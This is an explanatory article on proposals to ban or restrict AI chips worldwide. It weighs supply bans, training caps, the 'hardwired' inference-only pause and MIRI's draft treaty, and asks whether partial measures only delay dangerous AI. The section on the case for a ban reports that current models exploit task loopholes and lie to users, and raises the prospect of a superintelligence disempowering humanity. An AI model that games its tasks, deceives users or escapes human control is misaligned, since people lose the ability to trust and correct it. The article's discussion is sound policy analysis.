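# Global Bans on AI Chips as a Response to Advanced AI Risk, and Whether Partial Measures Only Delay It

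## AI chips and the ways a ban can be full or partial

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems need them in very large numbers. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide ban on making, selling or freely using these chips, so that nobody can build a system that humanity cannot control. Others propose partial measures, such as a legal limit on the size of training runs, export controls, a register of chips or a pause on new data centres. Would a ban on AI chips stop dangerous AI, and would partial measures also stop it or only delay it?

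### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers found that the same hardware suited AI, because both jobs consist of simple calculations on many numbers at once. Google has since designed its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon has designed the Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the price of one chip at tens of thousands of dollars and reports that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost the entire supply.

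A modern AI model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Software runs examples through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for instance when somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

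Developers and regulators state the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference.

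Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of chips. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours. A single H100 would need about 28,000 years to do that work, while 100,000 working together would need a little over 100 days. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

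Running one copy of a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. A copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But a popular service runs many copies at once and so needs thousands of chips, and the industry as a whole uses more computing power for inference than for training. The same chips can generally do both, so a company with a large fleet for its chatbot customers could also use it for training.

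### Why chips are a target for control

Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, and no government can recall them once they are public. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through its hardware because chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Their case rests mainly on three properties: outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, their holders can keep them from others, and regulators can count them.

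Large clusters are detectable because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. It would also need an industrial building, a grid connection and permits. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds the building still has to look inside or get a report from the operator to learn what the chips are computing.

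Access to AI chips can be withheld because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Chips can be counted and have published specifications, so a regulator who knows what a cluster contains can work out how long it would take to complete a training run of a given size. There is no comparable calculation for the talent of a research team. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats the three properties but cautions that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, and that none of the three jurisdictions had set up an independent technical means of checking them.

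### The argument for a ban and its origins

Supporters of a ban reason roughly as follows. Several companies intend to build superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so engineers don't write its goals and can't reliably identify them afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. A far more capable system with goals of its own could permanently disempower humanity, and plausibly end it, on purpose or as a side effect, leaving no chance to try again. If AI systems take over AI research, the final stage of development might take only months or a few years. Supporters conclude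 that development must stop everywhere until somebody knows how to make such systems safe, because otherwise the least cautious developer would carry on.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of the danger, write that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower chance. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. These are personal judgements about differently worded questions, and nobody can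 measure the probability itself. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had guidance from over 100 experts, describe some frontier risks as already causing documented harm and others as uncertain but potentially severe. They warn that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Two texts from March 2023 brought the idea of stopping to a wide public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories (31,810 by the institute's count) wanted AI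 development in general to continue, but with time for shared safety protocols and for new regulators, who would among other things track "large pools of computational capability".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME the same month, he called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, and to track every GPU sold. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowered over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He wanted no exceptions, even for governments and militaries, and argued that states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

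The letter set its limit at one model, and its pause could end after six months. Yudkowsky's ceiling had no end date and would fall over time, on the assumption that a fixed limit becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with less computing power. Neither text called for a halt to chip production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, includes a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would pause the making of new AI chips worldwide. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute also went beyond its earlier letter, with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

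### Six ways a restriction can be partial

A restriction can fall short of a full ban in several ways, and it may be strict in one but loose in another.

The simplest way for a ban to be partial is to cover only some countries. In October 2022 and October 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has extended the controls to chipmaking machines. Export controls apply to goods crossing a border, so they do not cover chips that Chinese companies produce at home. Nor do they by themselves cover the capacity that a Chinese company rents in a data centre abroad, so American officials have proposed further rules for cloud services. According to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A limit in the United States alone would therefore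 leave more than a quarter of that computing power uncovered.

Any rule also needs a line between AI chips and other processors. The American export rules draw it by performance, so chips below the line stay legal, and a buyer can try to compensate by buying more of them. Leaving some chips unrestricted is partly deliberate. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and Barnett and colleagues hope that a halt could exempt consumer computers, unless dangerous training comes to need very little hardware. A rule could also distinguish ordinary AI chips from inference-only chips, which would run existing models but be impractical for training new ones.

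A ban on production or sale leaves existing chips with their owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used around 1.7 million. Half of one per cent of that stock, or 100,000 H100s, could train a model like Grok 4 in some 100 days if the chips had fast connections to one another. The computing power of newly sold chips is also doubling every nine months, so the size of the exempt stock depends heavily on when a ban begins.

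Restrictions by use forbid some computations and permit others, most often by limiting large training runs while allowing inference. Their appeal is that people could keep the AI services they already have. But the boundary between training and inference has become less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training, which refines a model after its first long training run, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule that counted only the first run would miss both. Exempting armed forces would leave a similar gap.

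Better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer FLOP, and a limit on hardware doesn't stop people from looking for them. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling was one answer. Another is to prohibit certain lines of AI research outright, as both MIRI papers propose. This is much more intrusive than a limit on chips, because the possible measures Barnett and colleagues list include tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers and monitoring their computers.

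Finally, a restriction can be temporary. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and a later plan called *A Narrow Path* would prevent the development of superintelligence for two decades. Other proposals would end the restriction when a condition is met, such as scientific agreement on safety. Restrictions without an end date can also be revoked. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made developers report training runs above a set size, but his successor revoked it in January 2025.

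The table compares five kinds of measure, each in its usual form, in these six respects. A supply ban stops the production of AI chips worldwide, or at least of those capable of frontier training. A training cap legally limits the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. A data-centre pause stops the construction of new data centres. A reporting rule requires developers to disclose large training runs, or to accept extra duties for them, but does not forbid the runs. The main example in force is the EU's AI Act, which attaches such duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

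| Measure | Countries | Type of chip | Existing chips | Uses | Research | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply ban | All | Frontier-capable chips | Exempt | No distinction | Free | None fixed |
| Training cap | All under a treaty, one under national law | Any in a large cluster | Covered | Only training above the limit | Free unless the treaty adds limits | Often a safety condition |
| Export controls | Named destinations | Above a performance line | Mostly exempt | Little distinction | Free | At the exporting government's choice |
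| Data-centre pause | The place that adopts it | Any in new buildings | Exempt | No distinction | Free | Often a set term |
| Reporting rule | One jurisdiction | Any | Covered | Large training runs, which stay legal | Free | On repeal |

Even the supply ban does not cover existing chips or research. Barnett and colleagues call controls on these "helpful extensions" and think that stopping chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without them. Whether they are right depends on how many chips exist when production stops and how quickly research reduces the number needed for a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would close more of the gaps by combining a training cap, monitoring of existing and new chips, and limits on research. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which is meant to bind every country. It would still let people run today's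 models and train small ones without approval.

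## Proposals to stop the supply of chips

Inspectors who enforce rules on the use of AI chips have to keep checking for as long as the chips work. Halting production leaves them fewer chips to check, and they can enforce the halt at a few factories. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that tracking new production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

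### Where governments could stop production

The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all American, so the US government could order them to stop. But a design is a set of files, and companies elsewhere, such as China's Cambricon, can create their own, so a halt that relied on the designers alone would be easy to evade.

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV lithography machines. *AI breakout time*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts their price at about $400 million each. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion piece by the Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint published in English, reports that each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three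 cargo planes. The mirrors inside come from one German company, Zeiss. Either the Dutch or the German government could therefore stop the supply of new machines by itself.

A production halt at ASML, which makes EUV machines, would stop new factories first and chip production only later. Existing factories own EUV machines and would keep making chips with them until they ran short of spare parts and maintenance. *AI breakout time* is therefore too optimistic when it claims that strict oversight of ASML, or a total production halt there, would lock down the whole supply chain at once.

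Halting production at the factory is the fastest way to stop the supply of chips, and almost all AI chips come from one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A rival could not easily replace TSMC by hiring its engineers. As the newsletter essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* explains, no single employee knows how to make the most advanced chips, and only the company as a team can do it. An order from Taiwan's government could end most of the world's AI chip production within months, since only the wafers already in progress would be left.

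But TSMC's advanced factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental burden of AI video, reports that the four big AI chip designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025. A government that closed the factories would also lose the other 88 per cent. To stop only the AI chips, it would need inspectors inside who know which designs the factory is printing. They could check the masks, the stencils through which the machine projects the pattern, because each design needs its own set.

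The two remaining steps are much more specific to AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the logic die quickly enough to keep it busy. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists three HBM manufacturers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory stacks and the logic die into one unit, and TSMC does much of this work too. The same four designers took about 90 per cent of both HBM and advanced packaging in 2025. The South Korean and US governments could cut off the memory, or Taiwan's government could cut off the packaging, with little effect on phones and laptops.

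A ban based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still miss some machines. The American company Cerebras makes a wafer-sized processor that has 44 gigabytes of memory on the silicon itself and can train models. A ban would have to identify such designs by what they can do, since they do not contain the usual parts.

Raw materials offer a few more points of control. Eichengreen and colleagues mention high-purity quartz, which comes from a handful of places, and refined rare earths, which only a limited number of countries can supply. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it also has some power over the chain. Any one of the governments named here could cause serious disruption, but a lasting halt needs several of them to cooperate, because a government that acted alone would give the others a reason to replace what it supplied. *The Closing Window* also raises the more speculative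 danger that a new manufacturing method could produce AI chips without today's enormous factories, which would give governments far more sites to watch.

### How many chips there are already

The value of a production halt depends on the stock of chips that exists when it begins. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and finds that the computing power of new sales doubles every nine months. If sales have always grown at that pace, manufacturers sold about 12 million of the 20 million in 2025 alone. On the same trend, they would sell about 30 million in 2026, and the total would pass 40 million around the end of September and reach 50 million by the end of the year. These rough extrapolations do not subtract chips that have failed or that owners have scrapped.

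Based on Epoch AI's geographical shares, roughly 14 million of the first 20 million chips ended up in the United States, about 2 million in China and fewer than 4 million elsewhere. OpenAI used less than a tenth of the total, so a register of existing chips would have to cover the cloud companies and other businesses that hold the rest, as well as the leading AI laboratories.

Running for a year, this stock of twenty million H100s would supply about 175 billion H100-hours, enough for some 700 training runs the size of Grok 4's or a single run of about 3.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Nobody could actually assemble that single run, because the chips are in thousands of buildings, belong to competitors and are already in use for other work. The figure is therefore an upper limit, but even a run well below it could train a model far larger than Grok 4, and the limit has roughly doubled since.

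### Stopping production and leaving the rest alone

The simplest proposal is the Chip Production Moratorium, which Barnett and colleagues analysed in July 2025. They believe it might delay dangerous AI by decades without any further controls. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the existing stock of chips, unless a dangerous model needs hundreds of times the computation of Grok 4 or the owners of the chips cannot pool them. The estimate has also become less plausible since they published, because the stock would have roughly tripled on the nine-month trend.

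Stopping production has another advantage, which is clearest in an economic model of a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagined two rival countries that both stop developing frontier AI, with one of them six months behind. Either could restart in secret, so each needs enough time to discover the breach and respond. In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months:

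K(t) = K<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>t/6</sup>

Here K<sub>0</sub> is the computing power at the start and t is the number of months since then. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. After 24 months a cheating country would have 16 times as many chips and would do research four times as fast. The time the weaker country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 months, although neither side has broken the agreement. As this time falls, deterring a breach takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the two countries.

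If production stops, K(t) stays flat, and in the model the time to respond stops shrinking. This is an advantage over an agreement that limits only training and lets factories keep making chips. The specific numbers deserve less weight, because Gan took several from a forecasting group's scenario, assumed others, and describes them as illustrative. Halving the assumed cost of monitoring, for example, moves the limit from 18.9 months to 31.8.

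*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes the same measure for a different reason. Anybody who holds a model's weights, whether published or stolen, can remove its safety training for a negligible sum compared with the tens of millions of dollars that training cost. The author therefore expects that others will soon have whatever the leading laboratories build, without the safeguards, and doubts that it matters much whether the lag is three months or eighteen. The author agrees with Sastry and colleagues that nobody can contain ideas or code, but thinks data centres are also easy to hide, which leaves chip factories as the remaining point of control.

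The point about public weights is a good reason not to create more capable models, but it does not show that production is the only place to act. The claim that data centres are easy to hide is doubtful at the scale that matters today. By the figures in Sastry and colleagues, 100,000 H100s would draw at least 125 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection. The claim would be much stronger if better algorithms allowed dangerous training on a few hundred chips. But a production halt would help little then either, because millions of suitable chips would already be in circulation, and models whose weights are already public would keep running on them.

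*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes going further by dismantling the industry that makes the most advanced chips. A halt can be reversed with one decision, but rebuilding TSMC would take years, so the world would have much more warning of a new race. Dismantling the industry would also take away most of the advanced processors that phones and computers use.

None of these versions restricts research. Aaron Scher, a co-author of both MIRI papers, has since argued in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that limiting hardware is not enough. Scher writes that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data, and that a durable halt would cover all three so that advances in one don't offset limits on another.

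### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper with a more detailed plan. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. They call it a "hardwired" pause because the limit on training would be built into the chips.

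The plan would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Factories would stop making training-capable chips, the kind Nvidia sells today, and make inference-only chips for approved models instead. Governments would meanwhile register existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody uses them for frontier training. As inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would retire the training-capable ones.

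The plan has two advantages over a plain moratorium. The old stock of chips eventually disappears, and people keep the AI services they already use, which reduces the economic cost of the pause and therefore the pressure to end it. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent research in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Each preserve would concentrate the hardware that the plan removes elsewhere, so its guards and rules would have to stay in place through any change of government in the host country.

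Eichengreen and colleagues estimate that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The plan's success depends on a type of chip that the industry does not yet mass-produce, and on how the old chips are handled until it does.

### What makes a chip unsuitable for training

To produce an answer, a chip carries out a forward pass, in which it multiplies the input by one layer of weights after another until it reaches the output. Training starts with the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as much computation as running only a forward pass on it.

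Training and inference differ more in their demands on memory. During training, the chips must store the intermediate results of each layer until the backward pass has used them, and then overwrite every weight. With the most common method, each weight and the data needed to update it occupy about 16 bytes, compared with one or two bytes per weight for inference. A model with a trillion weights needs about 16 terabytes in training, before counting the intermediate results. The chips must also exchange data constantly. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every GPU must share its results with all the others before the next training step can begin, so tens of thousands of them must work as one system.

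A designer can obstruct training on a chip in several ways. The chip might lack the operations needed for a backward pass, have too little writable memory, or have links too slow for a large cluster. It might run only models with an approved digital signature. The most drastic method is to build the model's weights into the circuit so that nobody can change them.

Ordinary inference chips do not meet this standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and a chip called Sohu as inference products that companies sell or have announced. It warns that owners could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort, and cites a blog post whose author did so with Inferentia. Other chips may already be unsuitable for training, for example because they can perform operations only in a fixed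 order. The paper rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years, but cautions that people would put substantial effort into defeating the restrictions.

Commercial pressure currently favours flexible chips, because a company that expects to replace its models within months has good reason to want a chip that will also run the new ones. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom developed an inference chip called Jalapeño, and in an interview with Tom's Hardware (2026) OpenAI's head of hardware denied that it suits only OpenAI's models.

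Chips with built-in weights already exist. The Toronto start-up Taalas has put a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip called the HC1. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, the chip's transistors store the model's 8 billion weights and perform the multiplications, so it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Taalas says that in its own measurements the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, and uses about 200 watts. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to a reference in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambricon, describes a similar approach, so both countries that matter most to the plan have engineers working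 on such designs.

The HC1 is still far from replacing the chips behind a leading chatbot, because its model is small. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 of these chips, each with a different part of the model in its circuits. A new model also requires a new chip, but the newsletter *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers and can deliver the new one in about two months.

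Eichengreen and colleagues point out that such chips are unattractive today because models are replaced so quickly, and that a pause would remove this disadvantage. A company could sell the same chip for years in a protected market, because no competitor could train a better model. The opinion piece in Mint warns that the developers of today's frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

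It is almost impossible for an owner to turn an inference-only chip back into a training chip if the model's weights are built in. The HC1 does have a small writable memory for adapters, which are compact sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it, or improve one slowly by trial and error using only forward passes. Either method would change how the approved model behaves, but neither would produce a new frontier model.

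Chips that keep their weights in ordinary memory and only make the backward pass difficult are riskier than chips with built-in weights. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, has a model attempt many tasks and then strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. A developer could run the attempts on a large fleet of inference-only chips and update the weights on a small, hidden cluster of old ones, provided the inference-only chips accepted the new weights. A signature check would prevent this only as long as nobody broke it, so built-in weights are the safer choice for a ten-year pause.

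Even with perfect inference-only chips, the hardwired pause would stop only new models. People could still get better results from approved models by using more chips to let them compute for longer before answering.

### Registering and replacing the old chips

Replacing the old chips would take up a large part of the ten years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows one to four years for the new designs. If factories then made inference-only chips at a rate between the estimated outputs of 2025 and 2026, or 12 to 30 million H100-equivalents a year, matching a stock of 50 million would take another two to four years. On these assumptions, the old chips would stay in service for roughly three to eight years after their production stopped.

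The figure could be lower, because a chip with built-in weights may do the work of many H100s when running its own model. Such chips also avoid the shortages of HBM and packaging. They would compete with phones and computers for logic dies, although ending GPU production would free the 12 per cent of those dies that AI chips use now. If demand exceeded that share, the industry would need new factories, which take several years to build.

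In the meantime, somebody has to know where the old chips are. Fithian expects a census to find the vast majority, because chips are expensive capital goods and companies keep records when they make, sell and depreciate them. He says an American business that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. This argument is persuasive for ordinary companies in countries with effective tax administration, but such records would do little to help inspectors find smuggled chips or those that belong to a government or an army.

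Fithian also argues that inspectors could miss a single computer and still catch an attempt to train a more capable model than today's, because of the scale required. He estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, at a data centre in Texas that he describes as larger than Central Park. Anyone trying to surpass it would have to divert a comparable number of chips from their normal work and hide what they were doing for months.

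But even if each of the 100,000 chips counted as five H100s, together they would make up little more than 1 per cent of the world's stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. A census that found 99 per cent of that stock would miss 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in under a month if one party held them all and could connect them. The missing chips would more probably be scattered among many owners, which would make them far less useful. So the worldwide percentage matters less than whether any one government could hide a few per cent of its own chips. The three professors acknowledge in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census. Inspectors' ability to check what a registered chip is computing depends on monitoring tools that Fithian says are still in development.

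### China's part in the plan

The paper covers only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, if each can be confident that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, perhaps to interest China in joining, but the full ten years is based on both countries taking part.

Fithian argues that China has come closest to building its own complete chip supply chain, because American and allied restrictions gave it a reason to try, but that it is still some way off. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but needs other components from abroad. According to PauseAI's page, which relies on information from around 2024, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make AI chips with a 7-nanometre process, but this was about three years behind what EUV machines allowed, and many of the chips were faulty. Older lithography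 can therefore produce AI chips, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers. If China stayed outside the agreement, a halt at ASML and TSMC would slow its chip production without stopping it, and China would be the only country still adding to its stock. Fithian agrees that imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI was using 1.7 million, though OpenAI may well have moved ahead since. China would therefore struggle to overtake the frontier in secret, but it could still have the hardware for a large training run, since 100,000 H100-equivalents are only 5 per cent of its estimated stock.

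The three professors describe the agreement as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains something now but loses more later, when cooperation collapses. They concede that policymakers in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for this. If cooperation did collapse, the American side could probably resume production sooner, because the world's best chip factories are in Taiwan and their most important suppliers are in countries allied with the United States. China would have reason to demand terms that offset this advantage, such as its own inspectors at TSMC and ASML, or the removal of the EUV machines from the factories for as long as the pause lasts.

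## Proposals to cap training and monitor existing chips

Several proposals leave AI chips in use but limit what their owners may compute, because switching the chips off would end today's AI services. The industry does not yet mass-produce the inference-only chips that might run those services instead.

The most detailed proposal is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It would ban training more capable general-purpose models, for decades if necessary, but let people keep using existing ones. The drafters believed that it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but conceded that the political will did not exist. They repeated both judgements in the conference version of July 2026, although AI researchers had gained eight more months to improve their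 algorithms.

### The limits on training

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without asking. A developer planning a larger run must first report it to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either side can refuse. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

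The draft would ban post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a limit aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the weights of many of them are public, so no government can stop people from running them. The limit is instead meant to keep people from improving them much. Any further training of an older model would count as post-training, so a developer could not escape the limit by calling the work something else. But the limit applies to each run, so inspectors would have to notice if somebody split a large job into several smaller ones.

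Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would also be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. Scher and colleagues describe this limit as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The limit is stricter than this comparison makes it look. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the limit allows, so with present methods nobody could legally train a replacement for today's leading models.

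The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it.

### The limit on private clusters

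An owner with enough chips could secretly ignore these limits, so the draft also restricts how many chips anyone may keep unsupervised. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together over any connection.

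The drafters chose 16 partly by calculating how long an illegal training run would take. They assume the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The table shows the results for clusters of several sizes and the date by which the drafters expect governments to have found them. The times for eight H100s and for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP follow from the same assumptions.

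| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | No duty to register |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
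| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

The proposal's arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the lowest and highest limits. An owner of 16 H100s would need two years to break the ban on all training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is impractical. The same owner could break the ban on post-training in only 73 days by downloading a strong public model and training it further in an ordinary office. The chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little to stand out on a power grid.

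Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a lower limit of eight H100-equivalents in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft treaty on the book's website, also uses 16 H100-equivalents, which a note describes as twice the limit that the book mentions as clearly safe. With eight H100s, the illegal post-training would take almost five months.

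Scher and colleagues accept that their limit may have to come down to eight chips. They set it higher because small clusters are hard to find. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Many owners could therefore break a limit of eight without much risk of discovery.

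Ordinary owners of consumer GPUs could keep them under either limit. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to 48–160 home computers, and a limit of eight corresponds to 24–80. Somebody with one or two gaming PCs could play games, run any model they had downloaded, and train small models. A PC with a third of an H100's capacity would need almost a year of continuous work to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the threshold at which training requires approval. But the owner could not join a few hundred volunteers training a model together over the internet, because their machines would count as one cluster.

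### Finding and supervising the chips

Under the timetable in the table, inspectors would be at every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, which is possible only if governments had located those sites before the treaty took effect. The two-year allowance for the smallest clusters conflicts with the text of the treaty, which gives each country 120 days to find, list and consolidate everything above the limit. Two years is more believable, because the authorities would have to trace these clusters through sales records, informants and undercover purchases.

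Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors inside. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

To find sites that a government has hidden, other countries would study satellite images, electricity use and the purchases of companies that build data centres. An aluminium smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre, so the drafters suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to confirm that it really is a smelter. Smuggled chips are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

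Some critics think this search is pointless because new chips will soon far outnumber the old ones. The drafters reply that the danger depends on the number of unsupervised chips, whatever their share of the total. They are right, and so the search does not become less important over time, at least until the old chips wear out.

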